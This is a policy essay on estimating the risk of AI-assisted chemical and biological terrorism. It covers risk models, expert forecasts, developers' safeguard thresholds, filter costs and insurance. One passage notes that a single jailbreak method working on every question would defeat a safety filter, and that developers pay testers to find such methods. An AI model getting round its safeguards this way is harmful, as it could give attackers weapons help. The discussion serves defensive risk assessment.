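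The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the plot. Splitting one 50% step into two 50% steps halves the estimated probability, though the plot hasn't changed. The steps are also rarely independent, since a group competent enough to get through the first five is more likely than most to manage the sixth. An analyst who ignores this will make the plot look harder than it is.

Even if such estimates are only opinions expressed as numbers, eliciting them shows where people's assumptions differ. If one specialist puts the probability of a particular step at 80% and another puts it at 50%, they can look for evidence about that step. They couldn't do that if one had called nuclear terrorism a grave threat and the other had called it far-fetched. Righetti's reviewers, for example, supplied their own values for the parameters of his model.

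I find no way round one condition on that reply, which is that someone has to record the reasons.

The Lugar survey did not do this for its numerical questions. When Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 of its answers, the type of weapon and the time period explained only 8% of the variation. The other 92% came from unrecorded differences between respondents.

### Nine predictions about a first attack

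Experts can also make their views testable by predicting what an attack would look like, as the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* did in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and ask how it came about. The four authors, including Antonia Juelich, the researcher behind the Boko Haram interviews, examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

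These predictions are about how an attack would happen, so years without an attack are not evidence for or against them. After an attack, the evidence would come from court records, chat logs, developers' own test results and official inquiries. Suppose a forecaster had predicted that a certain kind of mistake by a developer would be to blame. The prediction would gain support if investigators found that the mistake gave the attacker help they could not otherwise have got. It would fail if the attacker used a system without that fault or got everything important from somewhere else. If the records were missing or secret, the prediction should be judged unresolved.

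The test is fair only if someone defines "major" and "AI-enabled" beforehand. Otherwise, supporters could wait for an incident that fits and call it the first. Some predictions will also come true by luck. If each of the nine predictions had a 50% chance of coming true and they were independent, seven or more would come true about 9% of the time. This would happen more often if the predictions tended to succeed or fail together.

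A single attack would also test only part of what people disagree about. If the first one were a cyberattack, it would reveal little about pathogens or nerve agents. Forecasts of smaller events can be checked sooner and without anyone being harmed. Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that if someone repeated the laboratory trial, 7% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

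## Combining the evidence into a risk estimate

When an expert answers a survey with "0.3% a year", nobody else can see how they combined the evidence. A quantitative risk model puts that reasoning in writing. The analyst divides the route to an attack into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Righetti's model, built at the research organisation GovAI, is one of the few public attempts to estimate the probability of an attack from AI test results in this way.

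Righetti's model covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on its weapons, and the anthrax letters, which didn't cause an epidemic. The model also leaves out state programmes and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of a given ability, but this is valid only if his estimate for these attackers isn't too high.

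### Where the six numbers come from

The model multiplies six numbers:

- people: how many have the education and money to try
- capability: the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- evading detection: the share of those who would also get past the police and other practical obstacles
- attempts: the share who would actually try in a given year
- escalation: the chance that a release starts an epidemic
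- deaths: how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti estimates these for three groups and adds the results. The groups are about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. The table gives his figures for the STEM graduates without advanced AI.

| Input | Estimate | 90% range | High end divided by low end | Main source |
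|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 million | 10–40 million | 4 | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| Capability | 1% | 0.1–4% | 40 | Expert judgement |
| Evading detection | 26% | 10–70% | 7 | Reference classes, then judgement |
| Attempts | 0.03 per million a year | 0.003–0.3 | 100 | A few cases, reference classes, judgement |
| Escalation | 20% | 10–40% | 4 | Private expert judgement |
| Deaths | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | 100 | Natural epidemics as a reference class |

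Only the number of people comes mostly from direct data, and even that required some judgement. For example, older biologists may have lost their skills or never learned modern ones, so Righetti counts 45 years of American doctorates as about 16 recent years' worth.

He knew of no public study of how well non-experts do laboratory work, so he estimated capability from an earlier panel of 12 experts, who gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and from rough analogies such as error rates in surgery. Persistence also matters a lot. He assumed that only 8% of people who put in a month of work would keep going for a year. In the survey's median answers, 85% of the STEM graduates' successes came from people willing to work for at least six months. To raise the success rate much, an AI system would have to help the many people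 who give up sooner.

The reference classes for evading detection have very different success rates. In START's data, 263 of 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon succeeded (45%), but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48 (21%). Righetti also looked at 23 sophisticated heists, 18 of which succeeded (78%), and 32 plots to assassinate American presidents, two of which injured or killed the target (6%). Choosing a figure between 6% and 78% is largely a matter of judgement.

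There is even less evidence about attempts. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which a STEM graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been attainable, or about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots against presidents, which he thinks may be about as common, give a rate of about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, but he suspects those respondents misread the question. He settled on rates of 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.3 for biologists.

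The escalation figure is the hardest for outsiders to check, because he withheld details that might help an attacker. He multiplied three smaller estimates (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, then rounded up to 20%. Data on deaths from natural epidemics is plentiful, but the average depends heavily on the rarest epidemics. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

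### The results with and without AI

Without advanced AI help, the yearly probability is 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%), which corresponds to about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti then supposes two trial results. In one randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can produce a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In another, graduates with AI write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 with judges appointed by the US national security community. If both results occurred and nobody added safeguards, the probability would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) and the expected deaths to 14,000 a year.

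Mid-2025 models probably fell short of the laboratory threshold, since a 10-point rise lies outside the rough 95% interval for Hong and colleagues' result (from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise). Righetti also considers AI that helps people identify more dangerous viruses. In that case the probability rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes the average epidemic would kill four times as many people.

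### Why multiplying the table gives different answers

These results come from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likelier values picked more often, then multiplies the values together and records the product. Righetti repeated this 100,000 times. The 90% interval is the range left after removing the 5,000 lowest and 5,000 highest products.

Multiplying the rounded inputs in Righetti's summary table and adding up the three groups gives 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it, compared with his 0.15% and 1.05%. The gap is wider for deaths, at about 4,300 and 34,000 a year compared with his 2,000 and 14,000. Some of the gap is due to rounding, but much of it comes from lopsided ranges. Righetti often uses a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If deaths follow one with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million,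 but a few very large values pull the average up to about 2.7 million. His figure of 2.5 million is close to that average, but his headline results are medians, which can't be found by multiplying averages.

So the "expected" 2,000 deaths are not an average over everything he was unsure about. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, his medians and intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. These larger figures, though rough, are better for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the average harm it prevents.

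The detection row in the summary table can also be misread. In the text, Righetti defines its figures, 67% for biologists and 33% for the other groups, as success rates, and explains that biologists do better because they can more easily give a legitimate reason for their work. But the row's label describes people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make trained biologists twice as likely to be caught as novices. Reading the figures that way hardly changes the baseline, because the errors for the different groups cancel out, but it raises the multiplied figure for the AI scenario from 1.4% to 2.4%.

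The success rate for novices also varies within his report. It is 26% or 33% in the tables and 50% in the text. Using 50% would give 0.20% without AI and 2.0% with it. These differences are small compared with the width of his intervals.

### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find out which ones matter to the estimate. The figures below use the rounded inputs, so the baseline is 0.17%.

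| Change | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Capability rises as in the AI scenario, attempt rates stay the same | 0.81% |
| Full AI scenario | 1.4% |
| No AI, attempt rates ten times lower | 0.017% |
| No AI, attempt rates ten times higher | 1.7% |
| Full AI scenario, attempt rates ten times lower | 0.14% |
| Full AI scenario, attempt rates ten times higher | 13% |

In the full scenario, Righetti also assumes that more people would try if AI made success more likely, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists. That assumption accounts for almost half of the increase from 0.17% to 1.4%. One of his reviewers declined to raise the attempt rate because it seemed too speculative, and two others made a similar point. A laboratory trial couldn't show whether more people would try, because it measures what people can do when someone pays them to try.

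A tenfold error in the attempt rate would change the risk estimate more than the AI scenario does, which raises the risk about eightfold. Such an error is quite possible, because Righetti's 90% range for STEM graduates runs from a tenth of his estimate to ten times it. If attempts are ten times rarer than he thinks, the risk with AI is 0.14%, slightly below his central estimate without AI.

In the model, AI multiplies the risk by about eight whether attempts are common or rare, provided that the same error affects the estimates with and without AI. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how much AI might multiply the risk than for estimating the risk itself. Even this ratio depends on the capability figures being about right.

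If we treat the ranges as independent and lognormal, the attempt rate accounts for half of the uncertainty about the yearly probability for STEM graduates (measured as the variance of its logarithm), and capability accounts for about a third. For biologists, the attempt rate accounts for about 60%. The attempt rate also has the least data of any input with a large effect, and no obvious experiment would supply more, though governments may know of plots that the public doesn't. The escalation figure arguably has even less public evidence, but its range is only fourfold. A reader who doesn't want to rely on private conversations could reasonably widen that range.

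Without AI, biologists account for about 70% of the risk, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand people in the model. Their share falls to about 18% in the AI scenario because far more STEM graduates become capable. Under these assumptions, the main danger today is a trained insider like Bruce Ivins, and a sufficiently capable AI would shift that danger to people with much less training.

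### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to replace his inputs with their own and then give a final estimate, which could differ from the model's result. The specialists included Gary Ackerman of START and Kathleen Vogel, who stresses the social setting of laboratory skill.

| | Without advanced AI (90% interval) | AI scenario (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
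| Probability a year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Probability a year, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft with his figures and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this risk of anchoring. Even so, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's for some inputs.

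The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median probability tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. One person could consistently hold both views only if they expected epidemics to be less deadly in the AI scenario. More likely, the two medians came from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey is a somewhat better check, because its respondents hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. For the closest scenario, their median rose from 0.3% to about 2%. But they also counted laboratory accidents, and the two estimates aren't fully independent because Righetti used other answers from the same survey as inputs.

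### Attackers who learn and adapt

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for systems such as nuclear reactors, where equipment fails by chance. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that using it for terrorism is generally unjustified, because attackers gather information and respond to defences. The National Academies made a similar point in their 2008 review of the US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment.

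Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might expect strong defences against the top two and expect the bottom two to fail, and so choose the third. The two attacks that the experts ranked as most likely would then have no chance of happening.

An attacker who hasn't seen the analysis can also make its recommendation wrong. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on target B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at each of the two. A standard analysis predicts an attack on B, so it recommends protecting B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it wouldn't and attacks A instead.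 Protecting only B saves an average of 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

Past success rates can also mislead because they depend partly on who chose each type of attack. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical example in which attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. Yet B succeeded about twice as often as A among both skilled attackers (91% against 50%) and unskilled ones (10% against 5%). A had the higher overall rate only because nearly all the skilled attackers chose it. The success rates that Righetti takes from START could have the same problem.

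Barry Ezell, whose team had defended the method in 2010, replied that the critics had merely repackaged limitations his own paper identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that he hadn't refuted any of their examples. Both could be right, since acknowledging a limitation doesn't remove it. Brown and Cox also rejected the idea that intelligence analysts could simply take terrorists' knowledge into account, writing that this may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things the analysts don't.

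Their objection applies only partly to Righetti's model. Their clearest examples are about how to divide defences between targets, whereas he asks how often anyone will attempt one type of attack. But would-be attackers could still respond to AI. As he points out, someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance of success is more likely to start than someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance. He accounts for this crudely by doubling the attempt rate for novices. If attempts rose in proportion to capability in every group, the rounded inputs would give a yearly probability of 6.6% instead of 1.4%.

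Defenders would also respond, but the scenario leaves this out so that officials can judge how much safeguards might help. The 1.0% is therefore not a forecast of what will happen once AI reaches the threshold.

### False precision and speculation

A figure like 1.05% is more precise than the evidence supports. The top of its interval is 85 times the bottom, and the interval covers only the doubts that Righetti expressed as ranges, not the possibility that he chose the wrong steps. When a briefing quotes the figure without its interval, few readers will know that it depends on about two debatable cases and some private conversations.

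Brown and Cox go further and claim that expert probabilities for such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses, citing a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that forecasting shows promise where no objective reference class exists. Neither citation is enough to determine whether expert forecasts are useful for risks this small.

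The best reply to the criticism that the model gives its estimate false authority is that readers can enter their own numbers in an online version. This doesn't make the estimate accurate, and it doesn't help people who see only the headline. A less misleading headline would be that AI at this threshold might multiply a small and very uncertain risk by about seven.

Some critics object to the threat model itself. Righetti cites Peppin and colleagues (2024) among those who consider it speculative to say that AI makes bioterrorism more likely. That criticism is fair for the attempt rate, and for any claim that AI has already crossed his thresholds, which he doesn't make. It is less fair for the capability step, which researchers can test and have begun to test since he wrote. Dividing the route into steps at least shows which of the speculation experiments could replace with evidence.

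### Scenarios and pathways without probabilities

An analyst can also describe how an attack might happen without estimating how likely it is. One way is to write a scenario, a story like those that Bajema and Zarka's specialists worked through. This can reveal a step missing from a model. But adding detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable.

Pathway models are more systematic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from a hazard (an AI model with dangerous capabilities) to an event (the release of a weapon) to its consequences (mass injury and death). The resulting flowchart shows where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence. Because it can include steps for which nobody has data, it suits secret state programmes better than a calculation does.

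It can also cover risks that involve no attacker. In nuclear warning systems, for example, several minor faults could combine to cause a false alarm. Chin avoids the common term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker.

Risk assessments that leave out numbers can also be wrong. Chin classifies the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved in the activity. But most victims of an epidemic would have no connection with the attacker or the AI company, so under Chin's definitions the harm should count as external. The classification also treats the route to harm as linear, which does not account for attackers who change their plans when defences change.

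Pathways and calculations work best together. In Righetti's model, for example, AI's help with attack planning adds nothing to the risk. He assumes that AI would improve people's chances of evading detection, but that those who got that far would be less able on average than before, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. That may be wrong, but a flowchart alone wouldn't have revealed the assumption. It would show AI helping with both laboratory work and planning, and a reader might conclude that both add to the risk.

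## Making decisions and judging other people's assessments

An official who must decide about safeguards this year faces what Bengio and colleagues named the "evidence dilemma". Strict rules may cost money and slow medical research without preventing any harm, while waiting may allow an epidemic.

It matters whether anyone can reverse the decision. A company can loosen a filter within weeks, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, or undo an epidemic. Waiting makes sense only if useful evidence is coming. A laboratory trial can produce results within a year, whereas detecting a sevenfold rise in a small risk by counting attacks might take centuries. So there is a good case for adopting reversible measures now while running the trials that could show they are unnecessary.

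### Iraq and September 11

The administration of George W. Bush made both kinds of mistake within two years. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The claim was false, and it came from unreliable defectors and officials' own assumptions. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

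The initial suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had concealed a real programme in the 1980s. But when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no stockpiles, some supporters of war took this as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them. Suppose an official was 80% sure that the weapons existed, and the inspectors had a 60% chance of finding them if they did. After a search that found nothing, the official should have been about 62% sure. Staying at 80% would have made sense only if the inspectors had no chance of finding the weapons.

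The Iraq War is a poor argument against precaution in general. The mistake about Iraq's weapons did so much harm because the precaution was a war. An unnecessary filter on a chatbot would do far less harm and be easier to reverse. Researchers can also test an AI model directly, while nobody could directly test for weapons that might be hidden anywhere in a country.

In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. Senior officials discounted the warnings because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq and didn't regard a terrorist group as a comparable threat. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this error in 1962, in his preface to a book about Pearl Harbor: "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." Officials could make the same error about an attack that depends on AI,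 because it would also be unfamiliar.

The CIA's warnings before September 11 were about a particular group that had already bombed two American embassies, while warnings about AI are mostly about what an unknown person might do with a new tool. People also remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the many that officials were right to ignore. September 11 therefore shows that unfamiliarity is a bad reason to dismiss a threat, but not how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

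The same people underestimated the threat from terrorists and then overestimated the threat from a state, so an official can't avoid both mistakes just by being more cautious or more skeptical. In both cases they had a fixed idea of who the enemy was and gave too little weight to evidence against that idea.

### When a developer can't rule out danger

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Leading AI developers have sometimes placed it on themselves by applying stronger safeguards unless they can show that a model doesn't need them.

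In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block answers about biological weapons and with tighter security against theft of the model, although it hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the test results behind the decision. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11.

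Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was 2.8 times the internet score, or 70%. Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its range of 50% to 76% extended above it, while Sonnet 4's range of 31% to 53% was entirely below it. Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the need for stronger protection for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, even though every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures.

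OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic justifies its caution by citing the size of the possible harm, the difficulty of defending against biological and chemical weapons, and the possible lack of early warning. Another argument for caution is that a developer can test its model without safeguards and read the logs, while outsiders mostly can't. If outsiders had to prove danger before safeguards were required, a company could avoid them by not looking very hard for evidence.

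The main objection is that no test can prove a model harmless, so "we can't rule it out" could justify restrictions forever. That wasn't true of the 2025 decision, because the same trial cleared Sonnet 4. The criticism has become fairer since then, because Anthropic now gives the stronger protections to any model at least as capable overall as Opus 4 and reserves its expensive trials for weaker models. It didn't repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. All its models beat the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it reports that score only to follow the trend. Under the rule, tests can still determine which weaker models need the safeguards, but the company has described no result that would show a leading model doesn't need them.

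An AI developer could announce in advance what result would lead it to relax a safeguard. For example, it could promise to relax a particular filter if a large enough laboratory trial showed, with 95% confidence, that the model raised beginners' success rate by less than a stated amount.

Anthropic may be moving away from such rules. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment can use more of the evidence, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who sees the results can tell whether a score passed 2.8, but it is hard to imagine what would refute Anthropic's verdict that its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons is "very low but not negligible".

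In September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones (*System Card*, 2026). Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. In effect, the company presumes danger from known weapons, but for novel ones it looks for signs that the model could replace scarce human experts.

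The CB-2 finding is easier to refute, because a later model may overcome those weaknesses. It is also less certain than a simple "no". In June Anthropic had called the same judgement about Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so anyone comparing findings from before and after the change should check which threshold applied.

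Similar evidence should lead to similar safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi observed that Opus 5 looked slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, and asked why Claude Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. Opus 5.5 now has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the inconsistency is gone for the newer model.

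### What the safeguards cost researchers

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 and passed them to a less capable model. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, which cut biology blocks by about 85%.

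The cut suggests that most of the original blocks served little purpose. But it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new filter misses or how much of the remaining 15% is useful research. Without both figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether it found a good balance.

The filter still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which also has large benefits. Constantin's examples are live vaccines, which researchers can develop only by growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from toxins in snake venom. The filter may therefore most affect the scientists whose work would help most in an epidemic.

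Checking who users are instead of what they ask reduces this burden. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions a programme that lets organisations apply for access if the safeguards impede their biological research. By February, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters. A small laboratory with no compliance department may find it harder to qualify.

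Verification also does little to stop insiders. Anthropic offers its models without the filters to Americans with security clearances who work on secret government networks. Bruce Ivins, who sent the anthrax letters, might well have passed such a check.

### How wrong an estimate can be

An official doesn't always need an accurate estimate to make a good decision. Suppose safeguards that cost $1 billion are estimated to avert $50 billion of expected harm a year. Even if that estimate is fifty times too high, the safeguards would avert $1 billion of harm a year, which still covers their cost.

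Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. That is a reasonable round number, since the United Nations forecast in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion over two years. To avert $50 billion a year in expected losses, the safeguards would have to cut the yearly probability of such a pandemic by 0.5 percentage points. To break even, they would have to cut it by only 0.01 points, or one in 10,000. The official can therefore ask whether the safeguards achieve at least that much, which is easier than estimating the probability itself. For comparison, Righetti's central estimates with and without AI help differ by 0.9 points, though his model includes epidemics much smaller than COVID-19.

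The answer changes if the safeguards work poorly or obstruct medicine. All the figures below are invented.

| Assumption | Harm averted a year, if the estimate is right | Cost a year | How many times too high the estimate can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 billion | $1 billion | 50 |
| Safeguards work a tenth as well | $5 billion | $1 billion | 5 |
| Lost medical research costs another $9 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 5 |
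| Both problems | $5 billion | $10 billion | Not justified even if the estimate is right |

The table may still make the safeguards look better than they are. If they delay vaccines, both natural and deliberate epidemics will be deadlier, and that harm could far exceed $9 billion.

Safeguards work poorly if an attacker can switch to an equally good model without them. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between the risk its own systems add to what other developers' systems pose, and the risk there would be if the whole industry had similar models and practices. A filter on one model may prevent almost no harm, even when the same filter on every model would prevent a great deal.

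A filter's average success rate can also mislead. Anthropic expects a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a filter missed half of all dangerous requests at random, the chance that all 30 of 30 requests got through on the first attempt would be about one in a billion. But someone who found a single method that worked on every question would get all 30 answers. The assessor therefore has to ask both how often the filter fails and whether its failures are independent. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 to find and report such methods.

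A weakness of break-even reasoning is that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any cost. If the loss would be $100 trillion, cutting its yearly probability by one in 100,000 would be worth $1 billion. An analyst should therefore explain why the safeguards would achieve the assumed cut, and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, for example in screening orders for synthetic DNA.

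### How insurers manage without loss data

Insurers also have few cases to work from, and most respond by refusing or limiting coverage. The Geneva Association's *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), written with a forum of national terrorism insurance pools, reports that most ordinary property policies exclude CBRN losses or cap them at a low level. One event could produce more claims than insurers can safely cover, so an exclusion doesn't mean they think an attack is likely.

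Insurers that do offer cover rely on scenarios. They ask experts to devise plausible attacks and then calculate what each would cost. In a French scenario, a dirty bomb on the Champs-Élysées causes €10.7 billion of insured losses, about three-quarters of that from decontaminating 7,000 buildings. The figure excludes deaths and injuries. The state and its public reinsurer would pay 54%.

The US Treasury modelled two attacks on the same nuclear power plant. If terrorists crashed an airliner into it but the safety systems survived, losses would be about $4.6 billion. If saboteurs caused a major release of radiation, losses would be $245.9 billion. Private insurers and reinsurers would cover 0.4% of the larger loss, and nearly 92% would be uninsured unless Congress agreed to pay. These scenarios help an insurer decide how much cover it can afford to sell, but they can't show how often to expect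 such an attack.

Governments cover some risks that private insurers refuse, and they have reached very different decisions from much the same evidence. Britain and Spain provide unlimited state guarantees for some types of insurance, while the US programme limits total payments to $100 billion a year. Australia's pool covers chemical and biological attacks but not radiological or nuclear ones, and the pools in Austria, India and South Africa cover none of these four types of attack.

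How an attack is classified can determine whether insurers pay for the damage. In 2018 attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England. The British government held the Russian state responsible and didn't classify the attack as terrorism, so terrorism policies didn't apply. Most of the financial damage came from closed areas, lost visitors and cleanup. Ordinary business interruption policies didn't cover these losses either, because they generally required physical damage.

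Like insurers, officials can limit the worst loss without knowing how likely it is, for instance by paying for disease surveillance and vaccine factories. But a government can't refuse to take on the risk of an epidemic, as an insurer can. When private insurers exclude these losses, victims and taxpayers bear them.

If a nuclear accident in the United States causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the operators of all 94 commercial reactors share the excess, up to $165.9 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others. A similar levy might encourage AI companies to share evidence of misuse. It would be harder to administer because a radiation leak comes from a known plant, whereas an attacker might have used several models or gained nothing from any of them.

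### Getting better data

Confidential incident reporting could reveal cases that companies now keep to themselves. American pilots report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which publishes the lessons without naming them. A similar system for AI could collect reports of attempted misuse, failed safeguards and near misses. Each report should record what the AI contributed and what would probably have happened without it, because otherwise the system would mostly collect alarming transcripts. To estimate how often incidents occur, the operators would also need to know how many users and conversations each company had screened, and how.

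Hersman and Nelson propose going further, with partnerships that let people cleared to see both secret government intelligence and companies' own data combine the two. They want these partnerships to cover chemical and explosive attacks too, because someone exploring one of those may be rehearsing for a biological attack. Shared records would help with users who divide their work between several models, as happened in one of Anthropic's biological cases. They would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flagged a virologist and four others copied the flag, an analyst might count five warnings instead of one. Records should therefore show where each suspicion began, and researchers should have a way to challenge it.

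The most direct way to check whether AI's help has grown would be to repeat the laboratory trial each year, with the same tasks, new beginners and newer models. Each trial should include a group with only the internet, because videos and search engines change too. Three or four trials the size of the 2025 one would together have roughly enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. But the combined result would average over several generations of models, so one large trial of current models would be better for a decision about those models.

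Such trials could be cheap compared with the decisions they inform. A $10 million trial with a 5% chance of showing that a $1 billion safeguard is unnecessary would save $50 million on average, even before counting the chance that it reveals a danger.

Researchers should also publish trials that find no effect, so that readers don't see only the occasional positive result that arose by chance. When a finding is hazardous, the team could publish the size of the effect and the number of participants, and give the details only to a government reviewer.

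### Questions for any assessment

Vivid evidence needs particular care. In 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, held up a vial at the United Nations to show how small an amount of anthrax could cause panic. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a container of test tubes to a briefing for American officials in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Powell's vial was no evidence that Iraq had anthrax. Casagrande's test tubes were better evidence, since they suggested that a chatbot's answers could lead to real materials. But he was an expert, and the display couldn't show what a beginner would have managed or what a search engine would have provided.

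These questions apply to a demonstration as much as to a mathematical model.

1. What exactly is supposed to happen, and by when? In 2021 the British government judged it likely that a terrorist group would launch a successful CBRN attack by 2030. The Geneva Association counts two successful attacks worldwide from 2018 to 2023. At that rate, the chance of at least one small attack somewhere in nine years is about 95%, so the forecast is alarming only if it means a large one.
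2. What could the person have done without the AI?
3. How large is the effect? Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. In it, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure measures agreement and could be the same whether AI raised the risk by a fifth or tenfold.
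4. Are the sources independent? Anthropic supports its statement that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks by citing Righetti's report, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.
5. Which model did the researchers test, when, and with which safeguards?
6. Who checked the result, and what does the assessor gain from a high or a low figure?
7. What evidence would change the conclusion? If nothing would, the assessment is no use for deciding when to tighten or relax a safeguard.
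8. How wrong can the estimate be before the recommendation changes, and who pays if it is wrong?
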